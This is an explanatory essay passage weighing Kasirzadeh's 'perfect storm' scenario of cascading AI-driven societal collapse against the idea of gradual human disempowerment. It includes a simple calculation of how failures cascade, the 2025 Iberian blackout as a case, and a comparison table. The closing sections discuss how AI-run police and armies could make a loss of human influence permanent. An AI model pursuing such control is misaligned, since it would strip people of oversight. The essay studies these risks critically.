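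A disturbance such as a software fault in one bank spreads through that bank's connections to other banks, customers and suppliers. In a cascade, each failure overloads something else and causes more failures. Past a threshold, the system can't return to its earlier state. Separate AI problems can each push society closer to that threshold, until a modest shock is enough to push it over.

A short calculation (not Kasirzadeh's) shows why the threshold could be hard to see coming. If each failure causes k further failures on average, and k is below 1, one initial failure leads to a total of

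1 / (1 − k)

failures. The total is 2 when k is 0.5, 5 when k is 0.8, and 20 when k is 0.95. At 1 or above, the failures can go on spreading until they run out of things to damage. Society could therefore lose a good deal of its resilience while small shocks stayed small, and then lose the rest rather suddenly. Frequent small failures might give some warning, if anybody collected the figures.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a story set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm". Almost every device is online, even fridges and mirrors, and criminals use them to attack power grids. Fake videos and personalised propaganda are so common that people can hardly hold a rational public debate. Governments watch their citizens closely, and citizens trust them less. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than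 70 per cent of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that manipulation by AI had already weakened. People riot, and because they no longer know which news to believe, governments struggle to restore order. AI systems that worked well enough in normal times start to fail in hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

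None of the AI systems in the story has to be superintelligent, and no single one causes the collapse. The attack on three continents would be a remarkable feat, but a hostile government could plan it with AI tools. The story depends more on everything going wrong at the same time. Five independent conditions, each 30 per cent likely, would all occur together in only about one case in 400. These conditions probably aren't independent, since unemployment breeds distrust and distrust makes governments less effective, so the real probability could be much higher. As with gradual disempowerment, Jedlička complains that the story mostly leaves out the people who would notice these trends and push back.

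Real cascading failures give some reason for hope. On 28 April 2025, a chain of failures cut off electricity to almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal within seconds. Operators had restored most of it by the next morning, with help from the grids of France and Morocco. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the attackers hit so many countries that there may be no working neighbours to help. The blackout shows that a modern society can cope with a severe disruption for about a day, but it is much weaker evidence about whether one could cope for a month.

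She recommends that bodies in different sectors watch for harms that build up and share what they find, as financial regulators do with risks to the whole banking system. International monitoring of the most advanced AI would continue alongside this. The advice is sensible even if the full storm is very unlikely, because each of its parts would be harmful on its own.

### Collapse and recovery

Together, the events of the perfect storm would be a global catastrophe. Whether that catastrophe would be existential depends on what happens to the survivors. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies around the world.

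That explains why a collapse would spread, but not why it would last. COVID-19 killed millions of people, yet most economies were growing again within two years. Connections can help recovery as well as hinder it, since they carry food, spare parts and knowledge. For the collapse to be permanent, something would have to stop people from rebuilding for centuries, and the scenario includes no explanation of what that would be. A large nuclear war might do it, but studies of nuclear war don't show that it would. If it did, the weapons would matter more than the slow decline that preceded the war.

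*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies a similar test to the loss of influence. It describes a hypothetical scale from 0, where people have no meaningful influence over civilisation, to 1, where they have a great deal. Disempowerment is permanent only if the score is low and people have no realistic way to regain the influence they have lost. A society can depend on AI without scoring low. The score also depends on judgments about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count, so two observers could give the same society different scores.

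| | Loss of influence | Loss of resilience |
|---|---|---|
| What declines | People's control over institutions | Institutions' ability to survive a shock |
| What people might see first | Growing wealth and working public services | Frequent local crises |
| Does it need a triggering shock? | No | Yes |
| Most likely reason it would be permanent | Automated police and armies that can defeat any revolt | Damage that survivors can't repair |

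It is much easier to explain why the loss of influence would be permanent. If AI ran the economy, the police and the army, people would have nothing left to bargain with and no way to win a fight. But that would happen only after AI had replaced them in almost every important job, including much of the physical work. By Timothy B. Lee's estimate of when AI could manage without people, this would take about fifty years, and strikes and elections would still have some force during that time.

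The loss of influence and the loss of resilience can reinforce each other, since people who have little say over power grids and banks can't insist on making them safer. But both losses can't easily become complete. People would lose their influence permanently only if automated systems kept working through wars, blackouts and shortages of parts. If those systems were fragile enough to collapse when several crises hit at once, much of AI's power would collapse with them, and the survivors would have to run things themselves again.
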